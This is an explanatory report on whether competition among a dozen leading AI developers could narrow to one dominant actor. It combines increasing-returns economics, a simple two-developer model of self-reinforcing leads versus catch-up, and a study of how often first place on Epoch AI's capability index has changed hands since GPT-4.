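# Forces that could turn a few leading AI developers into one

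## What a single dominant pole would be, and who leads today

About a dozen companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The strongest are American, several are Chinese, and one, Mistral, is French. They compete for customers, engineers, chips and electricity, and the largest release new models every few weeks or months. Economists call such a market an oligopoly, meaning it has a few sellers, each so large that the others must respond to its prices and products. It is unclear whether the oligopoly will last. Rising costs or governments could shrink it, and in the extreme case one actor might remain that nobody else could hold back.

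The word "pole" comes from international relations, where a unipolar world has one great power and a bipolar world has two. In AI, a pole is an actor (a company, a state or a state-backed project) whose AI capability and resources the others cannot ignore or overrule. A single dominant pole is one actor so far ahead that no rival, or coalition of rivals, can check it. This is a demanding standard, because a company with the best product and 60% of sales would not meet it if the remaining firms could catch up by pooling their money and chips. Competition law has a lower standard for dominance. In the European Union, a firm is dominant once it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Regulators may then fine or restrain it, and a firm they can restrain is not a single dominant pole.

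### How developers build, run and compare models

A model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The whole process can take months. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Elon Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8, the next model from his company xAI,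 had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. He blamed part of the model's delay on a rewrite of the underlying software.

A developer pays a large sum to train a model before it can sell anything, then pays for inference, which means running the trained model, each time the model answers a request. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres, and a chip that is serving customers cannot train the next model at the same time.

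Popularity can therefore hurt an AI developer. Musk's Grok Bot is an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long, multi-step tasks. It had more than 600,000 daily users by late October, and on 1 November Musk wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will withdraw its popular GPT-5.6 on 23 December. The company said that retiring old models frees compute for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

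Most leading developers keep their models' weights, or parameters, secret and sell access over the internet, so the seller can cut a customer off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back the copies. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash as an open-weight model under a licence that permits commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Companies decide model by model whether to release weights, and they change their minds. The Chinese technology group Alibaba announced in August that it would release the weights of its Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it kept the successor's weights secret, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a comparison of Chinese models in the Korean online newspaper OhmyNews.

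A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models to compare them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into one index that weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. Its largest coding test measures whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a change the model wrote. Benchmarks become less useful over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of science questions because the best models' scores had little room left to rise. It also gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

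Even a sound score should be read with care, because small differences compound over a long task. According to OhmyNews, an agent that errs on 15% of its steps completes a twenty-step task less than 4% of the time, while one that errs on 5% completes it about 36% of the time.

### The frontier in early December 2026

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days of one another in November. On 3 December the main frontier developers, the organisations that build models at or near the highest capability available, stood as follows. The backers listed are the long-standing ones, because shareholdings in the independent companies change with every funding round.

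| Developer | Country | Newest model | Main backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Amazon and Google |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (12 October) | Own funds |
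| xAI | United States | Grok 4.7 (Grok 4.8 still in training on 10 November) | Its owner, SpaceX |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | Own funds |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash (10 September, revised 17 October) | High-Flyer, a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by late October) | Alibaba, among others |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 (November) | Own funds |

Mistral is harder to place. It released the open-weight model Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and may have released a newer model since. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

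A developer's newest model may not be its strongest. Google positions Gemini 4 Neon in the middle of its range and recommends Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out on 10 November, for the hardest and longest projects, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Some models are also sold only to certain customers. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use its enterprise security product.

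Who is ahead depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting. One step lower, the top models tie at 62, as the blogger thezvi noted in late November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Google claims third place for Neon, with 61.

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, produces a different order. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, lists Google models in the first three places of Arena's general ranking for 23–29 November, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder is tied with the third, and Anthropic has the rest of the top ten, leaving OpenAI with none. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 comes first and OpenAI has four of the top ten places. Votes measure what users like, which is not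 quite the same as ability, and the margins of error at the top overlap. Still, a company that was far ahead in general would presumably lead on both measures.

### Four kinds of lead

People who call a company "dominant" in AI may mean that it has the best model, the largest market share, the most compute, or power over its rivals. Different actors can hold these advantages, as three American companies illustrate.

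SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI. It has built so much computing capacity that it leases some to Anthropic, Teslarati reports. Yet Anthropic has the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, while SpaceX's own Grok 4.7 ranked 29th in Arena's web-page ranking in late November.

SpaceX also owns Grok Build, a coding tool formerly called Cursor, which offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. In August OpenAI told SpaceX that it meant to end the arrangement and proposed 12 November as the cutoff, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. On 2 December it reversed course and announced a new agreement with tighter rules on the use of its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The threat was an exercise of power over a rival, and OpenAI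 could make it because it controlled models the rival sold on to its customers. That power was limited, since Grok Build could have kept offering other companies' models. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, so it is unclear who gave more ground.

Market share is the most ambiguous of the four, because it depends on what one counts. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 outside peak hours. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to sell about 67 tokens to earn as much revenue as Anthropic does from one. A developer with low prices could easily process most of the world's AI text while collecting a small fraction of the revenue.

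A dominant pole is defined by its power over rivals. A better model, more customers or more chips could give a company that power, but none of them guarantees it. As of December 2026, no company is close to having it. The leading models score within a few points of one another, and the companies that make them rent each other's data centres and resell each other's products.

### Companies and countries

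If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI merged, the United States would have one developer in place of those five, but the number of poles among countries might not change, since one American pole would still face whatever China has. Conversely, one country could dominate all others while several of its companies still competed fiercely at home, provided that its government could direct what they did abroad.

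How far China is a second pole today is a matter of judgement. China's top model in Arena's general ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 1488 points, against 1527 for the leader. Under the standard formula for such ratings, this 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time.

The gap is wider on harder tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when the leader scored 58. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3, according to figures cited by OhmyNews. But with web search and the ability to run code, both scored about 64. Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so the comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat closer to Anthropic than it was.

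A pole needs resources as well as capability, and China's weak point has been advanced chips. According to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*, on 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and said those chips already handle a large volume of its real user traffic. This is evidence that Chinese chips can be used for inference, but it leaves open whether Chinese developers could train a frontier model without foreign chips. On balance, China's developers are too close behind for the United States to ignore, but it is much less certain that they could restrain an American project that pulled further ahead.

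The two levels also differ in who could restrain the leader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow if one project built AI of general human ability or beyond, argues that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling everyone else. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize control once the danger is plain. A state has no such authority above it, so to obtain a share of the technology, other countries would have to threaten war or withhold parts that chip factories need. Forethought published the note as work in progress, and the argument about companies assumes that the government notices in time and is willing to act. If the argument holds, a company could beat every competitor and still be some way from a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's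 term for a lead that would let its holder dominate all others.

### Mechanisms that could narrow the field

Several mechanisms could reduce the present oligopoly to one actor. If each generation of models costs more to train than the last, fewer developers will be able to pay for the next. A developer with high revenue can buy more compute, build better models and earn more from them. Users supply data that can improve a model, and the files, habits and stored conversations they build up make it harder for them to leave. AI systems that carry out AI research could speed up whichever developer has the best ones. Companies can also buy rivals, merge with them, or bind them through investments and supply contracts. Governments can take developers into public ownership or combine them into a national champion, a company that the state favours or creates to lead an industry. But followers can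 close the gap by imitating the leader's products, hiring its staff, reading published research or stealing its secrets.

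## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Some of these mechanisms help the leading developer, and others help those behind it. Whether only one developer remains depends on which effect is stronger. Long before AI, the economist Alfred Marshall showed that if several firms' costs fall as they grow, one of them eventually takes the whole market, but he could not work out which one.

### How small accidents can pick a winner

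The economist W. Brian Arthur offered an answer in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order, and each customer picks one and keeps it. Half of the customers prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from its use and improve it.

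Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts a numerical example from Arthur's paper. Customers choose between two technologies, A and B. At the start, each customer's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8, and each technology gains one point for every ten people who have adopted it. While the two are close, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each customer, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the two-point difference in taste. The market is then locked in, because even customers who prefer B buy A, and B never gets another customer.

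Technology A did not have to be better to win. Each technology starts with an even chance, and by the standard formula for coin-tossing games, a lead of ten adopters raises A's chance of taking the entire market to about 75%. The order in which a few early customers happen to arrive can therefore determine which technology later customers adopt.

Without increasing returns, the same accidents matter less to market share as the number of customers grows. Under constant returns, popularity doesn't affect a technology's value, so everyone always buys their favourite. After 100 customers the typical lead is about ten, which gives the leader 55% of the market. After 10,000 customers the typical lead has grown to about 100, but the leader has only 50.5% of the market. Under diminishing returns, popularity makes a technology worse value. Arthur's 1983 draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical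 Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out. If a technology gets too far ahead, even the people who prefer it buy its rival, so its lead stays within fixed limits. The draft also notes that increasing returns can run out. If both technologies stop improving with use, they can share the market.

Arthur assumed that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. As Puffert recounts, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that an owner that expects its product to be better in the long run can sell it below cost to early customers and recover the loss later. The objection applies to AI models because they have owners, but it is mainly an argument that the best product will win, and it does not rule out a single winner. Puffert replies that firms rarely know how their products will develop, so early events can still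 decide which firm takes the market.

### A model of two developers

Arthur's model is about customers, but a similar rule governs the speed of research. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let *a* be the natural logarithm of a developer's capability, so that adding a fixed amount to *a* multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Capability could be any quantity that grows by multiplication, such as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, the two developers' values of *a* rise at these rates:

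- Leader: g + φ × a(leader)
- Follower: g + φ × a(follower) + σ × [a(leader) − a(follower)]

Here g is the progress both developers would make anyway. The own-feedback rate, φ (phi), measures how strongly a developer's current lead raises its future speed. The catch-up rate, σ (sigma), measures how fast the follower closes the gap through imitation, hiring, published work or theft.

Subtracting the follower's rate from the leader's removes g, because both have it. What remains is φ times the gap minus σ times the gap. If *d* is the gap, it changes each year at the rate

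(φ − σ) × d

and after *t* years it equals its starting value multiplied by e^((φ − σ)t). If σ exceeds φ by 0.5 a year, the gap halves in about 1.4 years, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.5. If φ exceeds σ by 0.5 a year, the gap doubles in about 1.4 years. The table shows both cases for a leader that starts with 1.5 times the follower's capability.

| Years | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, if σ − φ = 0.5 | The same, if φ − σ = 0.5 |
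|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| 2.8 | 1.11 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 140 |

The last figure is a reason to distrust the equation over long periods, because φ and σ are unlikely to stay constant while one developer becomes 140 times as capable as another. Over a year or two, though, the equation can be used to test any mechanism. A mechanism by itself makes a lead grow only if it raises φ or lowers σ enough that φ exceeds σ. Anything that speeds up both developers equally cancels out, as g does.

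For the same reason, faster AI progress need not widen the gap. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if a 1% improvement in algorithms raised the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting the help that better AI gives researchers. They roughly estimate that the increase is below 1%, though rising. If they are right, research feedback alone currently makes φ negative. If two developers had equal staff and chips, the leader would find its next improvement harder than the follower would find its own, and the gap would close slowly even without copying.

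Above the threshold, φ would be positive and both developers would accelerate, but the gap would still close as long as σ was larger than φ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that developers who pass improvements to one another can accelerate together even when none could alone. Suppose two identical developers each need feedback of 1 to offset the rising difficulty of research, and each improvement returns 0.7 to the developer that made it and 0.5 to its rival. The sum is 1.2, which is more than 1, so progress speeds up for both. The gap depends on the difference, 0.2, which is less than 1, so the gap closes.

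### Shocks and changes of leader

Developers improve unevenly. One may lose months to a failed training run while another finds a better method. Suppose such shocks move the gap by about 0.2 in a typical year, which changes the ratio of the two capabilities by roughly 20%. If σ exceeds φ by 0.5, the gap fluctuates around zero and is smaller than 0.2 about two-thirds of the time. An ordinary setback is then enough to put the leader behind, and the two developers swap places repeatedly.

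If φ exceeds σ by 0.5, the lead may still change hands a few times while the gap is small. Eventually a run of luck puts one developer so far ahead that later shocks no longer matter. With the same yearly shocks, a developer leading by 0.2 has about an 84% chance of ending up permanently ahead, and one leading by 0.4 has about a 98% chance. This is close to Arthur's lock-in, except that the lead becomes irreversible gradually.

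The model therefore predicts frequent changes of leader when σ exceeds φ and few once φ exceeds σ. Frequent changes among otherwise evenly matched developers are hard to explain if φ has been well above σ for long. A long period with one leader is weaker evidence that φ exceeds σ, because the lead may have lasted without growing.

### A lasting lead and a growing lead

Suppose the leader has a fixed advantage that does not depend on its lead, such as a rich parent company whose money adds 0.1 a year to the growth of *a*. If σ exceeds φ by 0.5, the gap settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, where the follower's catch-up cancels the effect of the parent's money. The leader then stays about 22% ahead as long as the parent keeps paying. The lead persists but isn't self-reinforcing, because being ahead does nothing to increase it.

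If a failed training run halves a persistent lead, the lead grows back to 22% and stops there. A self-reinforcing lead halved by the same failure also starts growing again from the smaller gap, but it has no natural stopping point. If the setback were large enough to put the rival in front, the feedback would then favor the rival.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development, derives the same kind of resting point for two countries. Copying becomes less useful as the follower approaches the leader, because there is less left to copy. In the paper's simplest model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research therefore never loses first place, however freely the follower copies. In one scenario, the follower is six months behind and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stopped, the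 follower would still need twelve months to catch up. The six and twelve months are assumptions taken from another scenario, and the 81% is calculated from them, so none of these figures is a real-world measurement. But the reasoning explains why σ can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, which would take the follower's own research or good luck.

### When the rates change

The rates can change suddenly. σ would fall if the leader stopped publishing its research and kept its best model for its own staff, and would rise if someone leaked that model's weights. φ could jump if AI systems took over a large part of AI research. Soon after such a change, a gap that had been halving every 1.4 years could start doubling at the same pace, and its past trend would not have predicted the reversal.

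In Burtsev's model, a burst of feedback eventually ends because research within a given approach gets harder as its possibilities run out, which brings the feedback back below the threshold. A year with φ 0.5 above σ multiplies the gap by 1.65, and a year with φ 0.5 below σ reverses that growth. A temporary burst would matter much more if the leader used it to make a lasting change, such as buying the rival or taking over its chip supply.

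Rivals also compete for the same chips, staff and customers, which raises φ. Suppose two developers own 50,000 chips each. If the leader uses its higher revenue to order 10,000 new chips from a factory with spare capacity, it ends up 10,000 ahead. If no new chips are available and it outbids the follower for 10,000 of the follower's chips, it ends up 20,000 ahead, because the follower loses as many as the leader gains. Feedback through a scarce input can therefore be about twice as strong as feedback through an input whose supply can grow. A senior researcher's move from the follower to the leader has the same double effect, though the researcher may earlier have carried ideas from the leader to the follower.

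### What the model leaves out and what past data can hide

The model has exactly two developers, and both stay in the race. In reality, followers can run out of money, and one that is closing the gap may go bankrupt before it catches up. New developers can enter, sometimes with methods that make the leader's investment less valuable. A merger can suddenly remove a rival even when σ is well above φ. A government can combine several developers, take one over or hold one back, and followers can pool their resources against the leader. So φ above σ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a single developer to dominate. It only means that a lead grows by itself as long as the competitors stay the same.

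The two rates are hard to estimate separately because a history of gaps shows only the difference between φ and σ. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, prove that gaps disappear if investment brings diminishing returns and developers keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. They also find that AI developers have tended to improve most where they trailed furthest. This could be because developers that were behind copied others (a high σ) or because easier improvements were still available to them (a low φ). The distinction matters for forecasting because a leader can reduce copying by keeping secrets, but secrecy doesn't make its own next discovery easier.

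Past data also cannot show where a threshold lies if it has never been crossed. If σ has exceeded φ throughout the history of the industry, the record contains only shrinking gaps and changes of leader, and it would look much the same whether φ was about to overtake σ or never would. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on how AI might progress beyond human ability, notes that researchers have not yet formulated laws that would predict the course of self-improvement from its early stages.

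Even after φ passes σ, the change could go unnoticed for some time. If φ exceeds σ by only 0.05, a gap takes about 14 years to double. In the first year, a gap of 0.2 would grow by 0.01, while ordinary shocks would move it by twenty times as much. Burtsev similarly concludes that self-improvement as a whole can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can come from more chips and researchers alone.

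Developers also know more about their own position than outsiders do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model of AI competition in which others see a firm's internal capability only after a delay, when the firm deploys it. If the leader uses its best system internally for several months before releasing it, a public ranking will show a widening gap several months late.

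## Changes of leader since GPT-4

If followers close gaps faster than leaders widen them, the leader should change often. Checking this requires one measure that covers several years of models, but most single benchmarks become too easy within that time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which goes back to early 2023.

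### How the index works

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), handles this with a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has an unknown capability C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

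1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, goes from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it goes only from 39% to 59%.

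Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available scores at once. It uses no information about release dates, companies or compute, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly one point every 26 days.

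Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in September 2026 and 169 in early November. Part of that rise may come from a new statistical method that Epoch adopted in November, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

### The record from March 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

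Anyone can reproduce these figures from Epoch's September 2026 table by sorting the models by release date and marking each one that beats every earlier score. Seventeen models after GPT-4 meet this test, the latest being Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. They held the top score for a median of 48 days, excluding Fable 5, which still held it.

The lead has changed three more times since. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. They scored 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

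OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) says these two models top the ECI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no announcement of a further record by 3 December, so the series below leaves Fable 5.2 in first place, though the two may be very close.

Counting by company gives a different picture. The table merges consecutive leaders from the same company.

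| Company in first place | From | Days | Record-setting models | Points above the previous leader | Rough chance it was really ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 55% |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 1.1 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 75% |
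| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 | 6.6 | Over 99% |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 90% |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 2.4 | 90% |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 95% |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.0 | 90% |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 0.8 | 60% |
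| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 99% |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 24 so far | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | No estimate |

Only 11 of the 20 changes of leading model put a different company in first place. In eight of the other nine, one OpenAI model replaced another. Companies' completed spells in first place lasted a median of 84 days.

OpenAI's share of the time is larger still, at 80%. It led for 1,020 of the 1,269 days from 14 March 2023 to 3 September 2026, while Anthropic led for 210 and Google for 39. If Fable 5 did not actually pass GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, OpenAI kept first place until Fable 5.1 came out, and its share rises to 87%. With the count extended to 3 December, the two shares are 80% and 86%. GPT-4's long first year accounts for some of OpenAI's lead, but even without it OpenAI led for 73% of the days on the lower count.

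Five of OpenAI's record-setters are "Pro" versions, which use extra compute on each answer. They don't inflate OpenAI's share, because removing them cuts the number of changes up to June 2026 from 17 to 15 but leaves every change of company on the same date.

### How many of the changes were real

The change in June 2026 shows how easily a narrow lead can reverse. Epoch first listed Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, according to ProPakistani (2026). Epoch's summer table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Their uncertainty intervals, 158.4 to 170.3 and 158.2 to 169.2, overlapped almost completely. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch was revising the index's inputs during this period, and said in early July that the index would include seven newly tracked benchmarks.

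For each change of company, the last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the new leader's true score was higher than the old one's. These estimates assume that the errors in Epoch's September intervals are independent and follow a bell curve. The 99% for GPT-6 Astra is instead Epoch's own November estimate of the chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. Epoch can now calculate such chances directly, and it gave Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

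A difference between two models can be fairly certain even when their 90% intervals overlap a little, so counting only changes with no overlap would be too strict. Among the first 17 changes, only those to o1-mini and o1 would meet that standard. The 2025 changes between Google and OpenAI were probably real, but the early ones between Anthropic and OpenAI may have been noise around a tie. The June 2026 change is more certain if the Pro models are excluded, because Fable 5 was 3.8 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5.

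Statistical choices also affect the top of the ranking. Under the formula above, only a model of infinite capability would score 100%, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the result for depending on that cutoff. The strongest models earn the most perfect scores, so the cutoff can affect their ratings most.

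The choice of tests probably matters more. On 4 September, a day after Astra took first place on the ECI, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. The two models were good at different things, so changing the weight given to each test can change which one leads. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Within Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.1 did better on long office projects, while Astra did better on questions about long professional documents, by 33.2% to 26.2%.

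The same thing happened in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, although Google had not held the ECI record since December 2025. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra then came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, despite doing badly at software engineering.

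### Whether any lead kept growing

OpenAI led on 80% of the days, which could mean that its lead helped it get further ahead or that it had a lasting advantage of roughly constant size. The size of the gap between OpenAI's best model and the best rival model helps distinguish these explanations.

GPT-4 started with a very large lead. In Epoch's September table, it scores 16 points above Meta's LLaMA-65B, the best rival available in March 2023. By May the gap to Google's PaLM 2-L was 11 points, and by August the gap to Anthropic's Claude Instant was 5. Claude 3 Opus closed the gap in February 2024. The 16-point figure is approximate, because the early scores are uncertain by five points or more and the table contains few rivals from that spring. Still, GPT-4's lead disappeared during a year in which a self-reinforcing lead should have grown.

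OpenAI also lost its next large lead. When it released o1 in December 2024, it led its nearest rival by 7.5 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the lead to 0.9 points in February 2025, and Google overtook OpenAI at the end of March.

The 180 days from December 2025 provide the strongest evidence of a growing lead. OpenAI was 2.0 points ahead at the start, 3.6 in early March and 5.8 in late April, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. But Anthropic cut the gap to 4.0 points with Claude Opus 4.8 in May and closed it with Fable 5 twelve days later.

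All this fits a catch-up rate above the own-feedback rate, plus some advantage that kept OpenAI slightly ahead most of the time. Rivals took first place five times before November 2026, and each time OpenAI regained it after 16 to 86 days. That advantage may now be fading, since Anthropic has led for 110 of the 177 days since 9 June. But six months is a short period, and who led in the first part of it depends on the disputed order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

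### What the public record misses

The index ranks models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one in-house. OpenAI announced o3, its next model to lead the index, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Google's 16 days in first place that spring came after that announcement, so Google may never have led among internal models, though the version of o3 that OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced.

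Epoch's September table probably understates Anthropic's position in 2026 because it has no score for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April, when selected partners were already using it to find software flaws. Without that score, OpenAI keeps first place until June. If Mythos Preview was the strongest model, Anthropic took the lead up to two months earlier, and OpenAI's share of days in first place falls by about five percentage points.

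Both companies have again moved beyond their public models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the estimate was based on a newer internal model than the one behind Fable 5.2, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. METR also tested an early version of Fable 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

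OpenAI has disclosed how well its models predict unfamiliar text after pretraining. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. That gap can't be converted into ECI points, because OpenAI's pretraining barely improved on the same measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its ECI score rose from 126 to 153, mostly thanks to later stages of training. So outsiders know that both companies have stronger models than they sell, but not whose is stronger.

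Capability scores also leave out revenue, compute and price. A company could swap first place with a rival every few months while steadily buying more chips than anyone else, and the ECI would not reflect this until the chips produced a better model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), though Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. If the difference in cost is roughly right, it could matter more to customers than a few ECI points. A record score also does not mean that a model can replace staff. Hong tested six models, including the top two, on real work at Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

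The record is hard to project forward mainly because most of it predates heavy automation of AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's growing part in research could speed up progress, but they caution that this score is only one data point. Even if progress did speed up, that would not show that the leader was pulling further ahead of its rivals.

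### The companies near the top

A market can change leaders often while the number of contenders falls. Epoch's September table can be used to count the companies whose best model was within ten points of the record.

| Date | Record | Companies within 10 points | Companies within 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 126 | 6 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | 143 | 4 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | 155 | 6 | 3 |
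| 2 August 2026 | 162 | 8 | 4 |

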